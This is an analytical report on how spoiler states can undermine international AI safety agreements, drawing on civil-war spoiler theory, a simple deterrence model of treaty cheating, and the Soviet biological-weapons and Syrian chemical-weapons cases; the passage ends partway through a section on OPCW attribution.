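# Spoiler states and the fragility of international AI safety agreements

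## What a spoiler state is and when an agreement can withstand one

In an international AI safety agreement, governments accept limits on how they and the companies in their territory develop or use advanced AI. The declarations governments have signed so far are mostly voluntary and loosely worded, but researchers and some officials have proposed binding treaties with inspections and penalties. These proposals are modeled mostly on arms control and environmental treaties, and states have a long record of trying to weaken such treaties when they find them inconvenient.

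A spoiler state is a state that benefits from an agreement's failure and acts to bring that failure about. A government might want an AI safety agreement to fail because it believes that a cap on AI development would preserve a rival's lead, that inspections would expose its military secrets, or that a breakdown would hurt its rival more than itself. The term describes a state's motive and actions toward a particular agreement rather than a kind of country, so the same government can spoil one agreement while upholding another.

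### What an AI agreement would limit

An AI safety agreement could ban particular uses, such as giving an AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons. It could also require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, and guard model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. The most restrictive proposals would cap or pause the training of the most capable models, or forbid using AI to automate AI research.

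Most of this is hard to see from outside. A model is a file, and inspecting the building that houses it doesn't show what the model can do. Test results depend on who runs the test and how hard they try. Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is easier to observe because it takes physical machines, so most proposals count it.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model carried systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. If one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of that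 size would take 10,000 chips about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips draws more than ten megawatts of electricity, and only a handful of firms make the chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have something to look for.

Compute is still only a proxy for the capabilities the parties care about. Better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, so a fixed ceiling would permit more capable models every year. Developers also improve results by using compute after training, when a model works through a problem at length. The same chips also serve ordinary commercial customers. A cheating state could therefore do more with a small hidden cluster as time passed, and there would be plenty of genuine technical uncertainty for a state to exploit if it wanted to discredit an inspection.

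### Spoilers in civil wars

The idea of the spoiler comes from research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) uses the word for leaders and parties who believe a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Two disasters motivated the article. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of United Nations (UN)-monitored elections in 1992 and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda, Hutu extremists responded to the 1993 Arusha peace accords with a genocide that killed more than 800,000.

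In a slightly revised reprint of *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) argued that spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact, and that before then there are only combatants. An agreement creates spoilers because it has losers, and because the parties rarely come to value peace at the same time or on the same terms.

Inside spoilers sign the agreement but fail to carry out their main obligations. They work by stealth because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them against their adversary. They must comply enough to convince others of their goodwill but hold back enough to keep their armies ready. Outside spoilers have refused to join or been excluded, and they tend to attack openly.

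Stedman also sorted spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a bounded demand, such as a share of power or basic security for its followers, but may accept heavy losses before giving it up. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler falls between the two, with aims that grow when the costs and risks are low and shrink when they are high. A party can change type, mainly when the leader driving the spoiling is replaced.

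The remedies range from conciliation to force. Inducement gives the spoiler some of what it asks for. Socialization sets norms of acceptable behavior and uses rewards, punishments and persuasion to hold the spoiler to them. Coercion punishes the spoiler or reduces its capacity to do harm. Stedman matched inducement to limited spoilers and socialization, with some coercion, to greedy ones. Concessions strengthen total spoilers without satisfying them, so the remaining options are to defeat them or to use what he called the "departing train," in which outside powers declare the spoiler's demands illegitimate and carry on without it.

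Cambodia is the main example of the departing train strategy. The Khmer Rouge signed the Paris peace accords in 1991, then refused to demobilize and boycotted the elections. The UN mission rejected its demands, kept the election date and moved troops to protect the vote. China and Thailand backed the timetable, which showed the Khmer Rouge that the process would go ahead. The movement was still armed when the mission left in 1993, but it had lost its leverage, and a split nearly destroyed it in 1997. But because the strategy relied on the parties that stayed in the process, the UN depended on the incumbent government, the State of Cambodia, and tolerated much of its violence and obstruction.

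Rwanda had the opposite outcome. President Juvénal Habyarimana signed the Arusha accords, then stalled on the transitional government they required. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he moved. This put pressure on Habyarimana, whom Stedman classed as a limited spoiler. But the CDR, an extremist party outside the accords and a second spoiler, wanted the UN gone, so the punishment aimed at Habyarimana was a reward for the CDR. Stedman concluded that a threat to abandon the process works only if every spoiler wants the settlement to succeed. If one party is a total spoiler, the threat gives that party a veto. Any treaty whose members respond to a breach by ending the treaty would have the same problem.

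Such a threat also becomes less credible as the custodians, Stedman's term for the outside actors who oversee a peace, invest more in the outcome. The UN had spent $800 million in Mozambique by the time of the 1994 elections, and the rebel movement RENAMO no longer believed that the UN would walk away. RENAMO stayed in the process because it received money and recognition, and because neighboring states bluntly warned it when it tried to boycott the vote. Custodians also misread evidence. Stedman found that UN officials assumed signatories were acting in good faith and played down their violations, while mediators who had worked hard on a deal took any sign of willingness as proof that it could still be saved.

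### Who gets called a spoiler

All of this depends on a correct diagnosis, which critics doubt outsiders can make fairly. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, argued that the "spoiler" label can be part of the dispute. Peace processes are not always fair, and the powerful states and institutions that sponsor them decide what counts as a reasonable settlement. A group that resists an unfair process may look like a spoiler to the sponsors but a legitimate negotiator to its own people. They also held that every party has the potential to spoil, which makes spoiling "more an issue of tactics, not actors". In the same volume, Karin Aggestam pointed out that spoiling is hard to tell apart from hard bargaining, and that a party's goals can change during a negotiation while its label stays the same.

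The criticism applies with some force to AI. The states with the most compute are best placed to write the rules, and a cap on training runs would affect a country still building its industry differently from one that has already trained the leading models. If the leading states call every objection sabotage, they will miss the objections that would have improved the agreement. *Peace Building and Spoilers*, a companion article (Newman and Richmond, 2006), notes that some parties labelled spoilers want a fairer process and do not want to destroy it.

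There is also evidence that spoiling often does less damage to agreements than the cases of Angola and Rwanda suggest. *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (Nascimento, 2018) reviews a book by Andrew Reiter that uses a dataset of 300 civil-war peace agreements signed since the beginning of the 1990s. Reiter found that spoiling is fundamentally a bargaining tool, that people other than extremists use it, and that it seriously threatens an agreement only under specific circumstances. In some cases it strengthened the peace in the longer run, which would be hard to explain if all spoilers wanted to destroy it.

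Stedman had conceded part of this in advance, acknowledging that assigning permanent traits to leaders raises important questions about how much of their behavior comes from personality and how much from their situation. He defended the practice as a correction to scholars who explained everything by the situation. His own method starts from what the party did, demanded and said, and from the evidence of its intentions that existed at the time. This answers the charge of name-calling better than the charge of treating motives as fixed, since a diagnosis based on conduct can still be out of date a year later. It does give a usable rule, which is to judge a state's acts against a particular agreement and revise the judgment when the acts change.

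### From peace accords to treaties

A state can wreck a treaty without violence, so the violence requirement in Stedman's definition has to be dropped. Newman and Richmond had already dropped it, and their broader definition includes non-violent tactics, foreign states that support spoilers from a distance, and parties with "devious objectives", meaning those that join a process to gain time, recognition or material benefits without serious interest in a compromise.

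The custodian's role is harder to adapt. In the civil wars that Stedman studied, the UN and its member states stood outside the conflict and could offer money, troops or recognition. Nobody holds that position over a major power, so the parties to a treaty have to do the custodian's work themselves. The spoiler may be one of them, with a vote on the budget and, under a consensus rule, the power to block any decision. Stedman called patrons, the states that support a spoiler, the biggest potential liability in managing it and also a possible source of leverage. In a treaty between states, a patron may sit on the body that decides whether its client broke the rules. Spoilers may also help one another. *Counterpeace*, by Pogodda, Richmond and Visoka, describes processes that connect spoilers from the local to the transnational level, so blockages that look separate may form a pattern.

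International relations scholars have also used the word "spoiler" on the scale of the whole international order. *After Unipolarity* (Schweller and Pu, 2011) argues that what follows American dominance depends on whether emerging powers act as supporters, spoilers or shirkers. Roughly, a supporter helps to run the existing order, a shirker takes its benefits and leaves the work to others, and a spoiler tries to overturn it. The paper's main case is China, which it argues had no fixed blueprint for a new order. The Journalist's Resource summary of the paper lists three competing visions among Chinese thinkers: a new Chinese order, a modified liberal order, and a negotiated order in which different systems coexist. It reports that the negotiated order seemed closest to what China was then doing.

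The three roles help in analyzing treaties because they separate a state that will not contribute from one that wants the international order to fail. But they describe a state's stance toward that whole order, which is too broad for judging any one agreement. The tactics that Schweller and Pu described as undermining American authority include voting against the United States in international institutions and setting the agenda in regional organizations, and governments of every kind do both. *China's Aspirations and the Clash of Nationalisms in East Asia* (Schweller 2014) restated the argument that a rising challenger must first strip the dominant state's order of legitimacy. Even if that is right, the challenger may not want a particular safety agreement to fail, since a state can resent American leadership and still fear an AI accident.

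For any single agreement, a spoiler should be distinguished from free riders, holdouts and honest objectors, which can look much like it. Suppose a group of countries caps the size of training runs. A free rider enjoys the added safety without doing its share, perhaps by leaving its own companies unsupervised, but it does not want the cap to fail because it would lose that safety. A holdout stays outside the agreement and may or may not work against it, perhaps because it has no AI industry to regulate or is waiting for better terms. An honest objector opposes particular terms and would accept the agreement if they changed.

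The honest objector is the hardest to distinguish from a spoiler, since both may use the same procedures to delay a text for months. One test is how the state responds to a concession. A state that objected to foreign inspectors at military sites, and signs once the text protects those sites, was objecting in good faith. If it answers each concession with a new complaint, suspicion is reasonable, although Stedman's greedy spoiler behaves the same way and can still end up complying if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. The test takes time, which may be short when an agreement covers a fast-moving technology.

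States commonly undermine agreements in five ways. The first is covert cheating, in which a state secretly breaks the agreement while remaining a party, for example by hiding a training cluster and reporting full compliance. Such a state is the treaty equivalent of Stedman's inside spoiler. The second is exit, or open withdrawal. Many treaties permit this after a notice period, so a state can lawfully damage an agreement more by leaving than it would by violating it. The third is obstruction, in which a state uses the agreement's own procedures to delay, dilute or block it, such as by contesting agendas, withholding money from the inspectorate, or refusing the last vote that a consensus rule requires. The fourth is pressure on other states, through threats or favors, to abstain, leave or never join. The fifth is disinformation, in which a state spreads false claims to discredit the inspectors'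 findings or accuse compliant states of cheating.

None of the five acts proves a motive. Free riders also cheat, honest objectors also obstruct, and a government may leave a treaty because a new parliament dislikes it. The evidence of spoiling is stronger when a state combines several of these acts, and when they make sense only if it wants the agreement to fail. One example would be a state using up political capital to stop third countries from joining a cap that does not bind that state.

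### When detection deters

Expecting to be caught does not always deter cheating, though much writing on arms control assumes it does and so treats detection as the central problem. A small model shows where that assumption fails. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative, chosen only to show the direction of the effects.

Let C be what a state gains by complying and G what it gains by cheating undetected. Let p be the chance that others detect the cheating, and L the penalty if they do. Cheating succeeds with probability 1 − p and fails with probability p, so the state cheats when

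(1 − p)G − pL > C.

If C = 2, G = 10 and L = 20, the left side becomes 10 − 30p, which exceeds 2 only when p is below about 0.27. An inspectorate that catches a little more than one cheat in four is enough to deter this state, even though the state would gain five times as much from successful cheating as from compliance.

Now suppose that exposure makes the whole agreement collapse, and that the state gains S when it does. The condition becomes

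(1 − p)G + p(S − L) > C.

With S = 25 and everything else unchanged, the left side is 10 − 5p. Even when detection is certain (p = 1), cheating yields 5 and compliance yields 2. This state cheats at every probability of detection, so better satellites or more inspectors will not change its decision. The table gives the expected payoff from cheating for three values of S, compared with a payoff of 2 from compliance.

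| Chance of detection (p) | S = 0 | S = 25 | S = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 11.25 |
| 0.50 | −5.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | −17.0 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

In the last column, the payoff rises with the chance of detection. Once S exceeds G + L, which is 30 here, the state does better if others catch it, so it has no reason to hide. A free rider, by contrast, would be worse off if the agreement collapsed. With S = −10, a detection chance of 0.2 is enough to deter it from cheating.

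Detection therefore deters a spoiler only if the penalty is very large or the agreement survives the exposure. Each unit of S cancels one unit of L, so with S = 25, even certain detection fails to deter the spoiler unless L exceeds 23, and L must reach 45 to restore the original threshold of 0.27. If the agreement survives exposure, S falls to zero because there is no collapse for the spoiler to gain from. Partial robustness also helps. If a collapse would be worth 25 to the spoiler but exposure causes one only one time in five, S drops to 5 and a detection chance of 0.32 is enough.

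The model leaves out some factors that make agreements more fragile. It treats the penalty as independent of the collapse, but the parties who would impose sanctions are usually members of the agreement, and they may stop cooperating on penalties once it has collapsed. The value of p also depends partly on politics, because detection in the model's sense requires other governments to accept the inspectors' findings and act on them. Disinformation and friendly patrons both make that less likely. The model also omits exit, and a spoiler that could bring the agreement down simply by leaving would gain S without risking L.

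An agreement survives exposure if the other parties keep to their limits, at least for a time, after they learn that one member has cheated. Whether they do depends on whether restraint still benefits them. A ban on a weapon with little military value can survive a violation. A cap on AI training is less likely to survive if the parties believe that a hidden project could give the violator a decisive lead, because each of them would then have a strong reason to drop its own limits. An agreement with many members could still be worth keeping for the rest, provided that the violator was not far ahead. A treaty between only the two leading AI powers would have no other members to continue it, so deterrence would depend on the penalty alone.

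## The Soviet Union and the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of disease agents and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold a treaty's official records, along with the United States and the United Kingdom. But the Soviet Union also violated the convention from the day it took effect, through a secret weapons program that grew after the signing.

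The convention has no inspectors, and its text doesn't require parties to declare their laboratories. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to investigate. The Soviet Union, like the other depositaries, had a veto on the Council and could have blocked any investigation of itself. American officials accepted these terms because they thought the weapons had little military use. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive program in 1969, so joining the convention required little more of the United States. The ban also depends on purpose, since a party may keep and study dangerous organisms for vaccines or defense but not for attack, and an outsider can't easily tell which it is doing.

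### A weapons program under civilian cover

The Soviet program dated from 1928, according to a presentation by the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM, 2013). In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for vaccines and medicines. Its institutes secretly researched, developed and produced biological weapons, while the armed forces kept their own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. Roughly half of them worked for Biopreparat, which had about 40 sites. Satellites were little help in finding these sites because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine plant from above.

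Alibek also said he had believed the United States was running a similar program. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one. Regular inspections might have shown Soviet officials this much earlier, though they would not have swayed anyone in Moscow who wanted the weapons regardless.

The Soviet Union secretly violated the convention, but the evidence doesn't show that it was a spoiler. It had good reason to want the convention to last, because the ban discouraged its rivals from rearming. A state in that position fears exposure, so a modest chance of detection might have deterred it, but the convention provided almost no chance of detecting violations.

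### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. People can catch anthrax by eating infected meat, through the skin, or by breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference.

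The meat story had some support. Livestock south of the city had died of anthrax that spring, and local authorities had put up posters about uninspected meat and burned it at highway checkpoints. In 1988 Soviet physicians brought to the United States a detailed account of 96 cases, which attributed all 64 deaths to eating infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks" (Wade, 1994, *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*).

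Meselson had grounds for doubting the US government. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of attacking people with a toxin called "yellow rain," and he had helped to show that the samples were bee excrement. But his skepticism, which was right in that case, led him to the wrong conclusion about Sverdlovsk. Because there was no international inspectorate to investigate, outsiders argued over both accusations for years on partial evidence.

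Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team there in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) then refuted the official story. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. They took names and addresses from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked the names against gravestones. They interviewed relatives and survivors to learn where people had been before they fell ill. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

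The team knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. For 57 of them, that was in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside it. Those classes began on Monday, April 2, so the team concluded that these five were exposed no earlier than that day.

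Records from the city's airport showed a north wind blowing along the strip for most of that Monday. Fewer than 2 percent of wind reports for the rest of April showed the same direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. The six villages where livestock died lay on the same line, as far as 50 kilometers from the facility. The locations of these deaths were evidence against the meat story, which the deaths had earlier supported.

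This settled where the anthrax came from, but not what the facility had been doing with it. Meselson and colleagues estimated a far smaller release than American intelligence had assumed. Wade pointed out that the anthrax could conceivably have come from a large research experiment, which the convention permits, but asked why Moscow would then have gone to such lengths to lie. The question is fair, though secretive governments also lie about accidents that are merely embarrassing. The wind data came from an American archive and were of little use until someone knew where the victims had been. Inspectors with a right of access could have recorded the victims' locations in 1979.

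### Defectors and the Trilateral Process

Stronger evidence of a weapons program came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the United Kingdom in late 1989. British and American agencies already had considerable intelligence about Soviet biological work, but only his account convinced senior policymakers of its scale. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private because they also wanted his reforms to succeed. They did not take the matter to the Security Council.

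Gorbachev agreed to let a joint British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms gave the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories, and at one institute the hosts refused to let the team into some laboratories. Alibek, who had worked near the top of the organization, defected the following year and also gave an account of it.

Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, acknowledged the program in early 1992 and banned offensive work by decree that April. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying of Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. Yet officials soon began to retreat from the admission. The head of the committee that Yeltsin had created to oversee biological disarmament expressed doubt that the military facility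 was the source and promised an investigation. Its results had not appeared when Meselson and colleagues published in 1994.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on a series of mutual visits, the Trilateral Process, starting with non-military sites and moving on to military ones. American and British teams saw several Russian facilities, and Russian teams visited sites in the other two countries, including commercial drug plants. Russia never opened its military biological sites, and the process had stalled by the mid-1990s. Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits. He considered the process a significant achievement because it produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, but thought it "failed dramatically" because Russia would not account fully for the program. Considerable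 uncertainty remains about what Russia dismantled, according to *Russia Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

The Soviet case shows that a very large violation of a ban without inspections can stay hidden for nearly two decades. It is weaker evidence that inspections would have uncovered the violation. The visitors in 1991 knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them, and they still met closed doors and rehearsed explanations. A short-notice challenge inspection would have given their hosts less time to prepare, but staff can destroy biological material quickly. The convention survived the exposure of the violation. The United States and the United Kingdom did not go back to making biological weapons, and states continued to join the convention, which had 144 parties by the end of 2001, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research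 Institute (SIPRI). Restraint was easier for the two governments because neither thought it needed the weapons.

### Why the 2001 protocol failed

The parties spent much of the 1990s trying to add the missing verification. In 1995 they began negotiating a legally binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 the chair of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and it would have created an organization to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes to the text would win its support.

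American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats. As an article in openDemocracy explained, legitimate biotechnology has many of the same requirements as a weapons program, so inspectors' findings may be inconclusive. Even a secret military laboratory proves little, because the convention permits defensive research. The officials also feared that visits would expose the secrets of biodefense laboratories and drug companies, and that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

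Supporters replied that chemical and drug companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects confidential business information. They argued that declarations would give inspectors something to check, and that a cheat would have to keep a false account consistent across documents, buildings and staff for years, though they did not expect a visit to prove innocence. Washington was also accusing several countries of secret biological weapons programs at the time, which made its case against an investigative body harder to defend. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefense projects that tested the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention, raising suspicions that the United States was protecting its own work from scrutiny.

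The argument about inconclusive visits is the best American objection, and the Soviet cover stories of 1991 support it. But it doesn't justify rejecting all inspections, since even an imperfect system may deter a state that fears exposure. The United States also fails the test of the honest objector, who would sign if the terms changed. It did not want the convention itself to collapse, but it wanted the protocol to fail, and that December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate on the last day of a review conference. The delegates suspended the meeting for a year. The other parties could have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to. Dando and Whitby (2025), of the University of Bradford, concluded that "two decades have been wasted." They expect an effective convention will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

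### Accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

The lack of an inspectorate also makes false accusations hard to dispel. On March 8, 2022, two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova claimed that Russia had obtained documents proving that Ukrainian laboratories had worked on biological weapons. The statement appears in a collection by SSPC (2023), an Indian research group.

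Similar stories had circulated for years. CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, describes a wave of such claims that began in 1998, when officers who had run Russia's own chemical and biological weapons programs revived Soviet-era allegations. Leitenberg judged the claims about foreign laboratories false and had little doubt that the Russian government knew it. Most of those laboratories had once been linked to the Soviet weapons program, and American funding had since helped convert them to public health work.

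The first part of *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, describes how Russia and China linked complaints about American military biology abroad to the demand for a legally binding protocol, which many non-aligned states support. Because the United States had rejected such a protocol in 2001, Russia and China could tell governments in favor of inspections that Washington was avoiding them.

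The Security Council discussed the claims three times in two months. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programs, but she had no inspectors to send. Russia then called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, a procedure the parties had used only once before, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Delegations from 89 countries attended in September 2022. The United States and Ukraine presented a detailed rebuttal, according to the American account in HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), but the meeting ended without an agreed finding.

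A month later, Russia complained that its questions had not received "exhaustive answers" and threatened to use every procedure in the convention, according to the second part of *Biological Weapons Convention*. It then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission of investigation. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal on November 2, 2022. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favor, so it failed without a veto.

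Russia lost the vote, but it had kept the allegation on official agendas for eight months. Inspectors could have examined the laboratories and published their findings, although disinformation can also target inspectors, as it did over chemical weapons in Syria.

### Trump's AI proposal and the talks of 2026

Later in 2022, a review conference put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It created a working group to recommend, by consensus, ways of strengthening the convention.

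The United States then appeared to change its position. President Donald Trump told the UN on September 23, 2025, that he would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant." Biological weapons experts disagreed about how useful AI would be, but none expected it to solve the problem alone. Software that scans research papers or trade records still has to infer what a laboratory is for, and inspectors of AI data centers would face a similar dual-use problem. Fluegel saw the speech mainly as a political opening and urged diplomats to use it before the administration lost interest.

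Little came of it. The administration published no plan and submitted no working paper to the talks that December, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a longtime observer of the convention. Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research and detect outbreaks. On verification, he said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures," and his closing call for new thinking about verification did not mention AI. By August 2026, American delegates were questioning the words "legally binding" in the working group's text on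 verification.

The parties' annual meeting sat for only one day, the day of the American event, because Russia had blocked the adoption of the meeting's agenda. The working group had also failed to finish its report, and continued into 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. But in August the United States alone opposed letting donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, pay for assistance to poorer members. Russia, repeating its old complaint, wanted the report to take account of its proposal on overseas military laboratories. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that governments also remained divided over export controls, with some wanting easier access to biological technology and others wanting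 to keep the right to refuse it. Any of these positions could be obstruction or ordinary bargaining, and under a consensus rule either can stop the report.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but all of it was provisional until they accepted the whole. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding." According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), the last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026, with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who pointed out that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. Even full agreement would not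 immediately provide one, because the draft report would set up another working group to develop verification measures, and the next review conference, in 2027, would have to decide what to do with the recommendations.

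## Syria, Russia and the chemical weapons inspectors

Unlike the ban on biological weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. It took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. Syria joined in 2013, but it hid part of its weapons program from the OPCW and kept using chemical weapons in its civil war, while Russia shielded it from the consequences. The inspectors noticed gaps in Syria's account of its program early on, but for a decade they could not establish what was missing, and governments argued over whether to believe the inspectors.

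### How the OPCW checks compliance

Each party must declare any chemical weapons it holds and the plants that made them, then destroy both under inspection. It must also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, routinely inspects declared sites and compares what it finds with the declarations. This has worked well for declared weapons. By July 2023, every party that had declared a stockpile had destroyed it, about 72,000 tonnes in all.

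Routine inspections cover only the places a state has chosen to declare. Any party can also ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of an undeclared site in another party's territory at short notice, and the other party has no right to refuse. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may still protect unrelated secrets by negotiating what inspectors see, and it can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country.

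No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to accuse another state openly, may reveal how its intelligence agencies found the site, and gives the accused a propaganda victory if the inspectors find nothing. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more provocative a first request looks. An AI agreement could trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

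The OPCW's voting rules mattered as much as its inspection rights. Every member has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, where members try to decide by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, so no state has a veto.

### Syria's declaration

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes against the government of President Bashar al-Assad. To avert the strikes, and under Russian and American pressure, Syria agreed to join the OPCW and give up its chemical weapons, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It acceded to the convention on September 14. Two weeks later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118. The resolution obliged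 Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site or person they considered important, which was on paper a stronger right than a challenge inspection.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had carried them all out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Few disarmament operations have moved so fast, and the threat of force is the most obvious reason.

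The declaration soon looked doubtful. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check it. Over the following years the team raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. Syria had submitted 20 amendments by October 2024, according to the Syrian human rights advocate Fadel Abdulghany in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* Consultations between Syria and the team stopped for more than two and a half years, until late 2023, mainly because Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts. The Secretariat reported month after month that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

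Syria's conduct is better described as covert cheating backed by obstruction than as inside spoiling in Stedman's sense. The two look similar, but it isn't clear that Assad wanted the convention to fail. Membership protected him from air strikes for a time, and he had more to gain from a convention that others believed was working.

### Russia's vetoes and the vote to assign blame

The attacks resumed within months, mostly with chlorine. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that states don't have to declare, but using it as a weapon breaks the convention. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission, which could determine whether an attack had happened but not who had carried it out. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the attackers. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine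 attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. On October 26, 2017, they found the government responsible for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

Two days before that finding, Russia had vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, saying the Council should read the report first. After the report came out, Russia rejected it and vetoed two more extensions, on November 16 and 17. The last would have given the investigators only another 30 days. Russia complained that they had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the air base from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. Both complaints were accurate, though the investigators had not visited the town because it was too dangerous. These were reasons to improve the investigation, but Russia's vetoes ended it. Russia could veto inquiries into its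 own client, and it has also used its veto to protect North Korea.

Other governments turned to the OPCW, where Russia had only one vote. At a special session on June 27, 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. It could investigate only cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found an attack at least likely and the earlier mechanism had not issued a report. The team could not convict anyone or formally find a state in breach of the convention.

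Russia called the decision ultra vires, meaning beyond the organization's legal powers. Russia and other opponents, including China and Iran, argued that the convention had created a technical body, that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that a new function required an amendment. Supporters pointed out that the convention makes the Conference responsible for overseeing implementation and reviewing compliance. The convention doesn't mention attribution, so both readings are arguable. But one negative vote can defeat an amendment, so the procedure Russia preferred would have given it another veto.

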